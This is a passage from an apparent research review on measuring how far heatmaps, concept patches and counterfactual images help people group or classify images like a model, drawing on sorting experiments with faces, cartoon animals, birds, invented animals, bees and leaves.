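| 3A; 3A; 6B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Six pairs, each from one class | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
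| Twelve single images | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| One group of twelve | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The second participant, who separated the classes perfectly and then divided the As, arguably did better than the first. The second participant also scores higher on the adjusted Rand index and normalized mutual information, but not on accuracy after matching.

Another option is to compute purity in both directions. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* had five people group highlighted regions of bird photographs. It reports how much of each person's group came from a single network feature, and how much of each feature ended up in a single group. For the Laysan albatross, one annotator scored 0.68 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second. The annotator's groups were fairly uniform, but regions from the same feature were scattered across several of them, so this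 person had probably divided the regions more finely than the network did. Ordinary purity gives only the first score and would have missed this scattering. The researchers also compared the annotators with one another. Agreement averaged 0.78 when each group could match only one of the other person's groups and 0.91 when it could match several, so some of the disagreement was only about how finely to divide the regions.

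The choice of measure can change which condition scores higher. On photographs of defective magnetic tiles, Sohn and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how different two images are. One scored higher on normalized mutual information (0.193 against 0.179) and the other on the adjusted Rand index (0.120 against 0.112). These differences are tiny, but many effects reported in studies of explanations are also tiny, and researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their method. For a study with two fixed groups, accuracy after matching is probably the best main score, reported with its chance level. If participants choose the number of groups, the adjusted Rand index is safer, and researchers should also report how many groups people made in each condition.

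### Scoring the same groups twice

The scoring method described so far works equally well with the true classes as the reference. The score against the true classes and the score against the model's predictions can move in opposite directions, even when the model makes only two mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, a participant sorts six monarchs and six viceroys, numbered 1 to 6 within each species, into two groups without seeing heatmaps. The model labels all of them correctly except monarch 6 and viceroy 6, which it swaps. The participant puts monarchs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 in one group with viceroy 5, and the other six butterflies in the second group. Five of the six butterflies in each group belong to the same species, so purity against the true species is 0.83. Purity against the model's predictions is only 0.67, because only four of the six in each group share a predicted label. The model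 labels monarch 6 and viceroy 5 in the first group as viceroys, and monarch 5 and viceroy 6 in the second as monarchs.

The participant then sees the heatmaps. The one for monarch 6 shows what made the model classify it as a viceroy, perhaps a shadow across the hind wing that resembles the viceroy's dark line. The participant notices the shadow and moves the butterfly to the other group. The heatmap for viceroy 6 highlights a patch of wing where the line is faint, so the participant moves that one too and leaves the rest where they were.

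| | Purity against the predictions | Purity against the true species |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| With heatmaps | 0.83 | 0.67 |

With the heatmaps, the adjusted Rand index between people's groups and the model's predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.39, while the index between their groups and the true species fell from 0.39 to 0.02. The heatmaps therefore look successful if the groups are scored only against the predictions, even though they made people worse at separating the species.

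The gap between the two scores depends only on the images that the model gets wrong, because the prediction and the true class are the same for all the others. With two classes, a participant's choice on a misclassified image matches either the prediction or the true class, but not both. Suppose the model gets m of N images wrong and the participant agrees with it on r of those m. If each group stands for the same species in both scorings, accuracy against the predictions minus accuracy against the true classes is (2r − m)/N. In the example, r rises from 0 to 2, so the difference goes from −2/12 to +2/12.

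Something like this happened in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, where people predicted a classifier's labels and also gave their own. They judged whether each photograph showed baseball, and the explanations were the four images closest to it in the classifier's feature space. In the last block of 20 photographs, people who saw these neighbors predicted the classifier's label correctly 14.3 times on average, compared with 12.8 for people who did not. But their own answers were right only 93.4% of the time, down from 98.9% before the neighbors appeared and compared with about 98% in the control group. For one photograph, accuracy was 56% with the neighbors and 99% without.

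The gain in prediction is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was right about 14 photographs in each block and anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. The loss may also be larger than usual, because the researchers chose photographs whose neighbors often belonged to the other class. Still, the explanations changed some of the participants' answers even though they knew what baseball looks like, and non-experts sorting butterflies have much less knowledge to help them resist that influence.

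In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, participants who saw a misclassified image chose between its true label and the model's wrong answer. Heatmaps raised the share of answers that matched the model by 14 percentage points on these images and lowered it slightly on images the model classified correctly. Each additional match on a misclassified image was therefore a choice of the wrong label. But the researchers had asked what the AI would answer, so participants may have known what the image showed. In a sorting task, someone who moves monarch 6 to the viceroy group may believe that it is a viceroy or only that the computer would classify it as one. If the instructions say only "make two groups," the results can't show which. Asking participants to sort the butterflies twice, once by species and once by how the computer would group them, would distinguish the two.

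People can also adopt a model's mistakes without seeing any explanation. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that showing people a model's incorrect predictions made them more likely to be wrong themselves. People mostly agreed with the model already when it was right, so its correct predictions could not improve their accuracy much, but its incorrect ones could change more of their answers. With butterflies that non-experts can't tell apart, both correct and incorrect predictions could change many answers, and good explanations could raise both scores if the model is usually right.

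A study should therefore report both scores, along with how often participants followed the model's mistakes. If the score against the predictions rises while the score against the true classes doesn't change, this suggests that people learned the model's errors along with its correct distinctions. Learning the errors is useful for finding out where the model goes wrong, but harmful for teaching people about butterflies. The raw purities are directly comparable only if the predicted and true classes have the same sizes. If the model had misclassified two monarchs as viceroys, instead of one image of each species, its classes would have contained four and eight images. Guessing with two groups of six would then give an average purity of 0.68 against the predictions but still 0.61 against the true species, so a participant who had learned nothing would seem to agree better with the model.

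Sometimes nobody knows the true classes. The images in *Best of both worlds* had no labels, so the researchers used participants' own judgments instead. They also measured how well participants agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for predictions of the model's answers was 0.60 among people who saw both kinds of explanation, and 0.35 and 0.28 in the two comparison groups. Kappa for judgments of what the images showed was about the same in all three groups. A clustering study could check agreement by computing the adjusted Rand index between each pair of participants, though a high value might mean only that the overlays misled everyone in the same way.

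## How people group images without being told the classes

To judge how much an explanation helps, researchers need to compare the groups people make with it to those they make without it. Psychologists studying unaided sorting have found two habits that would matter in a butterfly study. People tend to make too many groups when they can choose the number, and they tend to divide items by a single feature when they must make exactly two groups. These findings come from studies of faces and cartoon animals, so they only suggest how people might sort butterflies.

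### Photographs of two strangers

In *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues gave 20 British students a shuffled deck of 40 photographs and asked them to sort the photographs by person. The deck contained 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities whom the students did not know. The researchers had taken the first suitable results of an image search for each name, so the lighting, expressions and cameras varied as they do in everyday life. They set no time limit and did not tell the students how many people were in the photographs.

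The students sorted the photos into a median of 7.5 piles, with a range of 3 to 16, so nobody found the correct answer of two. Almost all of their errors came from splitting photos of the same woman across several piles. They rarely put the two women in the same pile, making fewer than one such mistake each on average and never more than three.

When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both celebrities sorted the same cards, almost all of them made two perfect piles, so the photographs themselves didn't cause the students' difficulty. The students could evidently see the differences between photographs but didn't know which differences can occur between photographs of the same person. Ford and Keane gave a similar explanation for novices' trouble with Kannada numerals.

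Cluster purity would not detect these errors. A student who made eight piles of five, each showing only one of the women, would have a purity of 1.00 but an adjusted Rand index of 0.21.

In *Telling faces together*, Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the number of people. They gave 40 photographs of the same two celebrities to 40 students in Aberdeen. Half received the original instructions and again made too many piles, with a median of six. The researchers told the other half that the photographs showed two people. Ten of those 20 students sorted the photographs perfectly, and only two made more than two mistakes per face, although the worst sort had 11 photographs in the wrong pile. A second experiment, with 18 students in each condition, gave much the same result. Both groups took about seven and a half minutes, so knowing the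 number did not make people work longer.

One sentence of instruction therefore produced a larger improvement than most visual explanations could be expected to. If participants in a clustering study know the number of groups and the images are about as hard as these faces, many will do so well unaided that an explanation has little room to help. If they don't know the number, an explanation might help only by revealing it. For example, if the heatmaps come in two obvious styles, participants could conclude that there are two classes and merge their smaller piles without learning anything about the highlighted regions. A control group that knows the number of classes but sees no heatmaps would show how much of the gain came from knowing the number.

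People can also learn from sorting without any explanation or feedback. In their second experiment, Andrews and colleagues followed the sorting with a surprise test of 120 pairs of new photographs, in which students judged whether both showed the same person. Half of the pairs showed the celebrities from the deck, and half showed two other people. A third group of 18 students took the test without sorting anything first. The researchers found that sorting improved later matching. This result supports giving the comparison group in a clustering study as much sorting practice as the people who see heatmaps.

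Non-experts would probably mix the two butterfly species far more often than the students mixed the two women, even if they knew there were two species. The students had a lifetime of practice with faces and knew they were supposed to sort by identity, while people told only to make two groups of butterflies have neither advantage.

### Sorting by a single feature

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, studied how people sort items into a fixed number of groups when nobody tells them the basis for sorting. They drew ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each feature had two versions, coded here as 0 or 1, so four digits describe each animal. One family consisted of 1111 and the four animals that differ from it in one feature (1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111). The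 other consisted of 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The members of a family resemble one another, but no feature is common to all of them. Psychologists call this a family resemblance structure, and many believe that natural categories have it.

The researchers asked students to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural or sensible, and expected them to find the families. Instead, every participant sorted by a single feature, for example separating the four-legged animals from the eight-legged ones. This division is worse by a simple count of shared features. When the animals are grouped by family, each has on average 9.6 matching features with the rest of its own group and 6.4 with the other group, a difference of 3.2. Sorting by one feature reduces the difference to 2.0.

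Medin and colleagues then tried several ways to stop people from sorting by a single feature. When they added two more features, 19 of 20 people still sorted by one, most often head shape. Asking people to use all the features made no difference. In another version, they told 20 people that half of the animals lived on the surface of the water and half on the bottom, and labeled the best-adapted example of each kind. This is more help than most prototype explanations give, since it identifies a typical member of each class. Nineteen people still sorted by a single feature or simple property.

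In their written reasons, almost everyone in that version mentioned how features might help the animals survive, and the reasons usually covered more than the feature they had sorted by. Participants in a clustering study could likewise list several differences between butterflies when they had used only one to group them.

In a further experiment, each feature had three versions, so that no feature could divide the animals neatly in two. Of the 41 participants, 14 still sorted by one property. Some of them put the short tails in one group and the long tails in the other, then assigned the medium tails by tiny accidental differences in the drawings. Eight people reproduced the families, but only one of them described a method that relied on general resemblance. Most of the others had started with one feature and used a second to place the remaining animals. *A Two-stage Categorization Model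 of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) incorporates this pattern into a model in which people first look for one defining feature.

If a classifier's classes had the same structure as the ten animals, anyone who sorted by any single feature would agree with the classifier on eight of the ten, giving a purity of 0.80 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.28. Two people who sorted by different features would agree with each other on only six, and the index between their groups would be −0.08, slightly below the average for random sorting. A group of participants can therefore score moderately well against the model while agreeing with one another no better than chance. This pattern suggests that each person found a different part of the distinction.

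A heatmap that highlights one feature suits the way people already sort. It could be very useful if people would otherwise choose a conspicuous but irrelevant feature, as head shape might be, and the heatmap directs them to the one the model uses. To separate monarchs from viceroys, they may need only the line on the hind wing. But if the model combines several imperfect clues, a heatmap that always highlights the strongest may encourage people to use only that one, and in the example of the ten animals they would never score above 0.80.

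Highlighting several features doesn't guarantee that people will combine them. Later experiments by Medin and colleagues suggest that people combine features more readily when they can see why the features belong together. In one, 38 people sorted descriptions of patients' symptoms in which two pairs of symptoms always varied together. One pair, such as earache and dizziness, had an obvious link, and the other, such as sore throat and skin rash, did not. Twenty-one people sorted by the linked pair, seven by the unlinked pair and four by a single separate symptom. In another, the researchers showed 24 people cartoon animals with features such as beaks, feathers and webbed feet, and told them that half could fly. Nine people now sorted by family resemblance, although 14 still used one feature.

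A set of concept patches might therefore work better with a short statement of what connects them. Li reports an improvement on gulls with several separate features. People may have combined the features, or each person may have used whichever one was easiest to see. These possibilities call for different visual explanations, and a clustering study could distinguish between them by including birds whose features suggest different groups.

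These experiments measured people's preferences more than their abilities, because the researchers told participants there was no correct answer and the drawings had features that were easy to separate. Someone who believes the butterflies have a correct grouping may try several features before settling on one. Features are harder to separate in photographs, where they blend into one another and change with the angle of the wings.

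### Grouping the regions a network used

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, five people grouped highlighted regions from 691 real photographs of 12 bird species. For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of network features that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, and highlighted the region behind each feature. This produced 1,502 regions, about two per photograph.

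The participants went through the regions one species at a time, with all the regions for a species visible together. They could make as many groups as they liked, name them, move regions between them, and leave out any region that made no sense to them. The only restriction was that a group should not apply to just one or two images, and the researchers deleted the few groups that did.

For most species, people left out roughly 20% to 40% of the regions. They largely agreed on which ones to leave out. The most common outcome for a region was that all five people grouped it, and the next most common was that none did. Some of the rejected regions fell on the edge of the image or on a patch of background. Others were understandable but had too few similar regions to form a group. As a result, most people could account for every important region in fewer than half of the photographs, though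 they could nearly always account for at least one.

The groups also overlapped considerably. Average one-to-one agreement was 0.78, ranging from 0.69 for mallards and common terns to 0.96 for red-winged blackbirds. In one illustrated comparison, two people each made five groups. One person named them "wing," "beak," "eye," "head" and "head & wing," and the other named them "open wing," "eye," "beak," "nose" and "lower body." The "wing" and "open wing" groups shared 23 regions, so the two people had seen much the same thing but named it differently. Comparing the groups themselves avoids mistaking different wording for disagreement.

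The agreement scores are somewhat inflated because they count only regions that both people had grouped, which excludes the most confusing ones. The experiment also had no condition without highlights, so it can't show whether the highlights made people more consistent. Five people are too few to say much about how the public would group such regions.

Participants can't use the location of heatmaps to tell two similar species apart if the heatmaps highlight the same body part on both, as with the beaks of the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. The black-capped vireo could pose the same problem, because for more than 88% of its images, people's groups reduced the network's explanation to a single concept, "eye."

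### Continuing a group that a computer made

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* tests whether people can tell what belongs in groups made by a computer, rather than asking them to make the groups themselves. After seeing ten images from a group, each participant chose which of two new images belonged to it, so guessing would be right half the time. In total, the experiments used about 12,000 different tests and 25,829 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk.

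The 99.0% accuracy on ordinary labels came from 20 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classes included monarch butterflies, king penguins, odometers and punching bags. The wrong image came from another class chosen at random, so a person who had just seen ten monarchs was usually choosing between another monarch and something completely different. The result is almost no evidence of whether people could tell a monarch from a similar butterfly, such as a viceroy.

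The researchers were more interested in groups made without labels. They used two self-supervised methods, SeLa and MoCo, which learn image features from unlabeled photographs. SeLa groups images as it learns, but MoCo does not, so the researchers ran a standard clustering algorithm on MoCo's features. Each method produced 3,000 groups.

To measure how closely a group followed the ImageNet labels, the researchers used a different kind of purity:

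Π = 1 − H / log K

Here H is the entropy of the labels in the group and K is the number of possible labels, which is 1,000. A group with a single label scores 1, as it does with cluster purity. For mixed groups, the two measures can differ widely. A group split evenly between two labels has a cluster purity of 0.50 but scores about 0.90 on this scale. A score of 0.50 corresponds to an even mix of about 32 labels, and a score of 0.30 to about 126.

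The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Each figure comes from 600 answers about ten groups. In the last two columns, the wrong image came from the most similar other group, as measured by a network's features, instead of a random one.

| Π of the group | SeLa, random alternative | MoCo, random alternative | SeLa, similar alternative | MoCo, similar alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
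| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

When the alternatives were random, people struggled only with the least pure groups, many of which consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. Above a purity of 0.5, they were almost always right, even though such a group can mix dozens of labels. This mixing was often due to problems with the labels. One SeLa group plainly showed babies, but ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the group was "bassinet."

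When the alternatives were similar, accuracy fell to about 64% on average. Even for the purest groups, people were right only about three-quarters of the time. This result is more relevant to a clustering study, where all the images look alike, and it suggests that unaided people would find many of a model's finer distinctions very hard. However, some of those distinctions may not have existed. The programs made three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels and often split one subject into several groups, so the "wrong" image could show the same thing as the right one, in which case a heatmap could help only by leaking the label.

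Other visible splits had little to do with the usual categories. SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and indoor volleyball from beach volleyball. Both programs tended to group dogs by fur, color, surroundings, activity or pose rather than by breed. A non-expert sorting photographs of dogs could easily do the same, and would then agree with these programs without learning anything about breeds.

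The researchers also replaced the ten example images with a short written description of the group. For the least pure SeLa groups, descriptions written by people raised accuracy from 71.8% to 84.2%. Someone looking at ten blurry photographs of different subjects may keep searching for a shared object, while a phrase such as "low quality photo" identifies what the images have in common. For the least pure MoCo groups, the descriptions lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.3%. One likely reason is that a description of a mixed group may cover only some of its images, so people who rely on it reject others that belong.

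## Two invented animals: explanations against a grid of sorted images

How useful an explanation seems depends on what it is compared with. In the sorting experiments with faces and cartoon animals, participants without explanations had only the images. Someone studying a classifier can usually see its predictions too, and may learn a lot by comparing images that it classified differently. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations add anything to that. Its participants learned to recognize two invented animals and then, rather than sort images, judged which attributes, such as color, mattered to a classifier.

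### Peeky and Stretchy

The researchers made the images with Two4Two, a program that builds each animal from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other can slide along the spine. The sliding pair is closer to the middle of the body in animals called Peekies and farther out in those called Stretchies. Leg position runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies at 0.52 or below and Stretchies at 0.48 or above, so an animal with legs between those two values could be either.

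Within this overlap, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the classifier could benefit from using color where the legs didn't help. Color gradually became random further from the overlap. Block shape was random within the overlap, but outside it Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, so shape added no information beyond what the legs provided. Background color and posture were unrelated to the class.

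A trained classifier may not use every pattern in its training images. To find out which attributes affected its predictions, the researchers changed one attribute at a time, which is hard to do with photographs, and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. Changing the leg position reversed the prediction for 41.7% of images, compared with 7.1% for color, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background.

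By this measure, shape was barely more important than background or the bend of the animal's spine (3.6%). But changing the shape moved the output in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the other two did not. A straight-line relationship with the attribute accounted for 75% of the variation in output for color, 31% for shape and less than 1% for background. So Sixt and colleagues counted legs, color and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. That seems reasonable, though a participant who called posture relevant wasn't entirely wrong.

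### The grid and its two competitors

The baseline was a grid of 50 images in ten rows and five columns. The columns ran from animals the classifier labeled Peekies with very high certainty, through "unsure," to those it labeled Stretchies with very high certainty. People could look for features shared within a column and for changes from left to right.

In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) showed 30 people an earlier version of the grid, which had 30 rows. The classifier had somewhat different biases. Of the participants, 83% recognized that the classifier used limb position, but only 43% noticed that it used color and 47% that it used rotation. The later grid was smaller because pilot studies had shown that participants' attention was limited.

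One group in the 2022 study saw counterfactual images instead of the grid. The classifier was an invertible neural network, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and can turn such a list back into an image. Its score is f(x) = w·z + b, where w and b are learned weights. Adding αw to z changes the score by α(w·w), and running the network backward gives the edited image φ⁻¹(z + αw). Each row showed one animal edited in steps from Peeky to Stretchy. The classifier itself produced the edits, so they included no changes introduced by a separate image generator.

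Another group saw concept explanations. The researchers extracted recurring patterns from the network's internal activity and kept the five that correlated best with its score, although the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. They illustrated these patterns with ten rows of five images and highlighted where the pattern occurred in each image.

### What people worked out

A first study tested only the grid, with 50 people, to check that it left room for improvement. The main study assigned each of 240 people to the grid, the counterfactual images or the concepts. They all watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings.

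| | Grid, first study | Grid, main study | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 43 | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Leg position | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal color | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactual images outperformed the grid by 3.7 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The two groups that used the same grid in different studies differed from each other by twice that. Counterfactual images helped people recognize the role of the legs and color but made them worse at dismissing the background. All three differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned the tests of individual attributes in advance.

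The exclusions may also have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. After reading participants' written answers, the researchers removed people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the instructions. They removed 9 of 80 from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If confusing explanations caused some of these misunderstandings, the table omits some of the people the explanations helped least.

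The concept group did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the explanations must have misled people. About 81% of the group thought the background mattered and 68% thought posture did, while fewer than half thought the legs did. Many had expected the explanations to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One person expected to see only the legs and the adjoining part of the spine highlighted, but found that the highlights always covered at least the whole animal. Another could not tell whether a highlighted animal meant that color, shape or rotation mattered. Colin and colleagues point out that heatmaps have the same weakness.

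The counterfactual images misled some people because the edits also slightly changed the background. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 dismissed the change as too small. When the researchers measured the edits with a second network, the background had changed by an average of only 0.045 on its scale, compared with 0.662 for leg position. An edited image of a butterfly could mislead people in the same way if the edit also slightly darkened the leaf.

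The grid also confused fourteen people, who were puzzled that animals with perfectly clear legs appeared in the "unsure" column. People in all three groups looked for rules without exceptions. One ruled out color because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals." Most people who reasoned this way missed the color bias.

### Which baseline a sorting task allows

"No explanation" can mean bare images, images with the model's predictions, or images already sorted by prediction, and these are very different standards. Accuracy with counterfactual images was 34.5 points above random guessing, but accuracy with the grid of sorted images was nearly as high.

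Sorting the images can help substantially by itself. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to describe the kinds of photographs in which a model failed to detect an object. The researchers counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate than usual on photographs that fit it. When students saw a random sample of the model's failures, 35% of their descriptions were correct. When they saw groups of similar images selected by two programs, 49% and 73% were correct, though only the second result was significantly better than the random sample. An explanation could therefore help more than unsorted images but less than the same images sorted.

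A clustering study can use only bare images as its baseline while people are sorting. Labeling each butterfly "monarch" or "viceroy", or even an anonymous A or B, would reveal the grouping, and a grid sorted by prediction would show the finished answer. The clustering task is therefore limited to the weakest of the three baselines, and any improvement over it could come from label leakage.

The stronger baselines could still be used in a practice stage. A third of the participants would study a mixed set of monarchs and viceroys. Another third would study the same photographs sorted into the model's two groups, without names, and the rest would study those groups with heatmaps added. Everyone would then sort new photographs without help. Comparing participants who saw the sorted photographs with and without heatmaps would show what the heatmaps add to the predictions. However, participants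 who saw the sorted photographs would have seen examples of each group, so their final task would be closer to classification than to clustering.

### Twelve hundred people and three species of bee

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) compared explanations with bare predictions on a much larger scale. They asked 1,200 people to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. One has a fuzzy orange thorax and a shiny brown abdomen, another has the same abdomen with a brown thorax, and the third is fuzzy and orange all over. Participants classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from a model and ten more alone. They could look back at a labeled example of each species at any time, so this classification task was easier than sorting unlabeled bees.

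The researchers divided the participants into six groups of 200. One group saw only the model's prediction, and another saw the prediction with the model's confidence. The other four saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation, which was either a set of concept patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, or three similar photographs from the training data.

Accuracy rose in all six groups when the model helped, but the groups with explanations did no better than those without. If the researchers had compared explanations only with unaided classification, they would have concluded that the explanations worked. People were also no more accurate on the last ten photographs than on the first ten, so there was no sign that the explanations had taught them to tell the bees apart. Chiaburu and colleagues note that tiredness may have contributed.

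Careless answers may have hidden a small benefit. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than three photographs right in any set of ten, but someone guessing among three species has about a 70% chance of getting at least three right in a set.

People accepted more of the model's mistakes when they were shown similar training photographs. On photographs that the model had misclassified, people who saw its predictions without an explanation agreed with it 47% of the time, or 52% if they also saw its confidence. The rates were similar with concept patches (48% and 45%) but higher with similar training photographs (63% and 69%). Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations in general encourage people to copy the model, but their figures support this only for the training photographs. Someone who doesn't know which similarities matter probably sees three similar-looking bees as good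 evidence.

### Whether photographs would give a different answer

Two4Two may make explanations look less useful than they would be with photographs. The animals consist of near-identical blocks, so a highlighted patch can't show anything as recognizable as a beak. Sixt and colleagues also designed the images to be difficult for existing methods. Color and block shape occupy the same part of the image, and a leg's position is meaningful only relative to the spine.

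They reply that real images pose the same difficulties, and that a method that fails on overlapping features in Two4Two would probably fail on them in photographs too. This is persuasive for overlapping features, such as the shade and texture of a bee's thorax, but less so for the line on a viceroy's hind wing, which has a separate location that a heatmap can highlight.

Schuessler and colleagues invented animals because people already have their own ideas about the familiar things shown in photographs. In an earlier study of horse photographs, some participants reasoned about specific riding equipment, so differences in what people already knew could affect the results.

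Concept explanations have since done better on photographs. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested a new method with the procedure of Colin and colleagues, in which a score above 1 means that explanations helped. It scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves and 1.15 on leaves, but only 0.87 on red foxes and kit foxes. So the objection is at least partly right, and concept explanations can help more than the Two4Two result suggests. But the comparison group had studied images with the model's predictions, and nobody saw a grid sorted by the model's certainty, so the method might still help less than such a grid.

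Simple displays can also outperform more complex ones on photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) tested how well people could predict what activates a feature inside a network. People who studied synthetic images designed to activate the feature were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who studied ordinary photographs that strongly activated it were more accurate, faster and more confident.

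More recent comparisons of explanations with predictions alone look much like the bee study. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Some saw only the suggested move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards. The explanations increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve play. However, with eight groups of about 13 people, the study could have detected only a large improvement.

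Choosing better examples may reduce the tendency to accept mistakes. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts saw similar images and then rated how correct a model's predictions were. They gave wrong predictions an average rating of 2.49 when a new method chose the images, compared with 2.83 when the images were ordinary nearest neighbors. Ratings of correct predictions stayed at about 4.3. Both groups saw example images, so the comparison doesn't show whether even the better examples would work better than showing the prediction alone.

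## Leaves and dog breeds: classes that lay people cannot tell apart

Most people cannot tell a birch-family leaf from a bittersweet-family leaf, and many cannot name the breed of a dog in a photograph. In tests of visual explanations, heatmaps helped people learn to classify leaves the way a model did. With dog photographs, neither heatmaps nor example photographs made people more accurate, and two of the explanations made them less accurate. Neither experiment involved sorting, but a clustering study needs images that people cannot already tell apart, so it matters why the results differ.

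### Two families of leaves

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people across three scenarios, which used huskies and wolves, leaves, and two species of fox. Participants had to pass a practice round with pictures of cats, a quiz on the instructions, and hidden checks that repeated an image whose answer was still on the page. The analysis covers the 723 people who passed, about 30 in each of eight conditions per scenario. Six conditions each used heatmaps from a different method, one used a placebo, and one had no explanations.

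In each of the three leaf sessions, participants studied five leaves and then guessed the model's predictions for seven new ones, which had no overlays. They could still look at the five examples while guessing. Altogether, they studied 15 leaves and guessed the predictions for 21 others.

In symbols, the utility score is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the guess of someone who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the guess of someone who has studied the same images without them. The overall utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, which in this case is almost exactly their average. With Saliency, the ratios for the three leaf sessions were 1.19, 1.15 and 1.05, so the utility was 1.13.

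The table shows the percentage of correct guesses about leaves after each session, followed by the overall utility in all three scenarios.

| Studied with | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Utility, leaves | Utility, huskies and wolves | Utility, foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Placebo | 72.0 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
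| Saliency | 83.2 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.5 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 78.8 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 76.5 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

On the leaves, Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) were significantly better than no explanation. Saliency raised accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points, or about two more correct guesses out of 21. The average advantage across the six methods shrank from about 11 points after the first session to 4.5 after the third, mostly because people without heatmaps kept learning from the labeled leaves. Heatmaps may have made people learn faster without raising the level they would eventually have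 reached, but three sessions are too few to tell.

The placebo was a map of the regions that tend to catch the eye, computed without the classifier. It scored 1.02 on leaves, so a colorful overlay alone did not produce the gain. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, which matches the results for huskies and foxes but not for leaves. Their pairwise tests compare the heatmaps with the baseline rather than the placebo, although the average gap between Saliency and the placebo on leaves was about 8 points. Label leakage can't explain the gain either, because participants saw no heatmaps while being tested.

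Saliency was the most useful heatmap method on leaves but among the least useful on huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM came first. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the features differ in size. Saliency measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the class score, so it can trace a vein or the edge of a leaf. Grad-CAM's map is much coarser than the photograph, but that doesn't matter when the model relies on a whole background of snow. This explanation is tentative because the differences between methods on leaves are small. If it is right, a clustering study with monarchs and viceroys should probably use Saliency or SmoothGrad, since the line on the hind wing that distinguishes them is thin.

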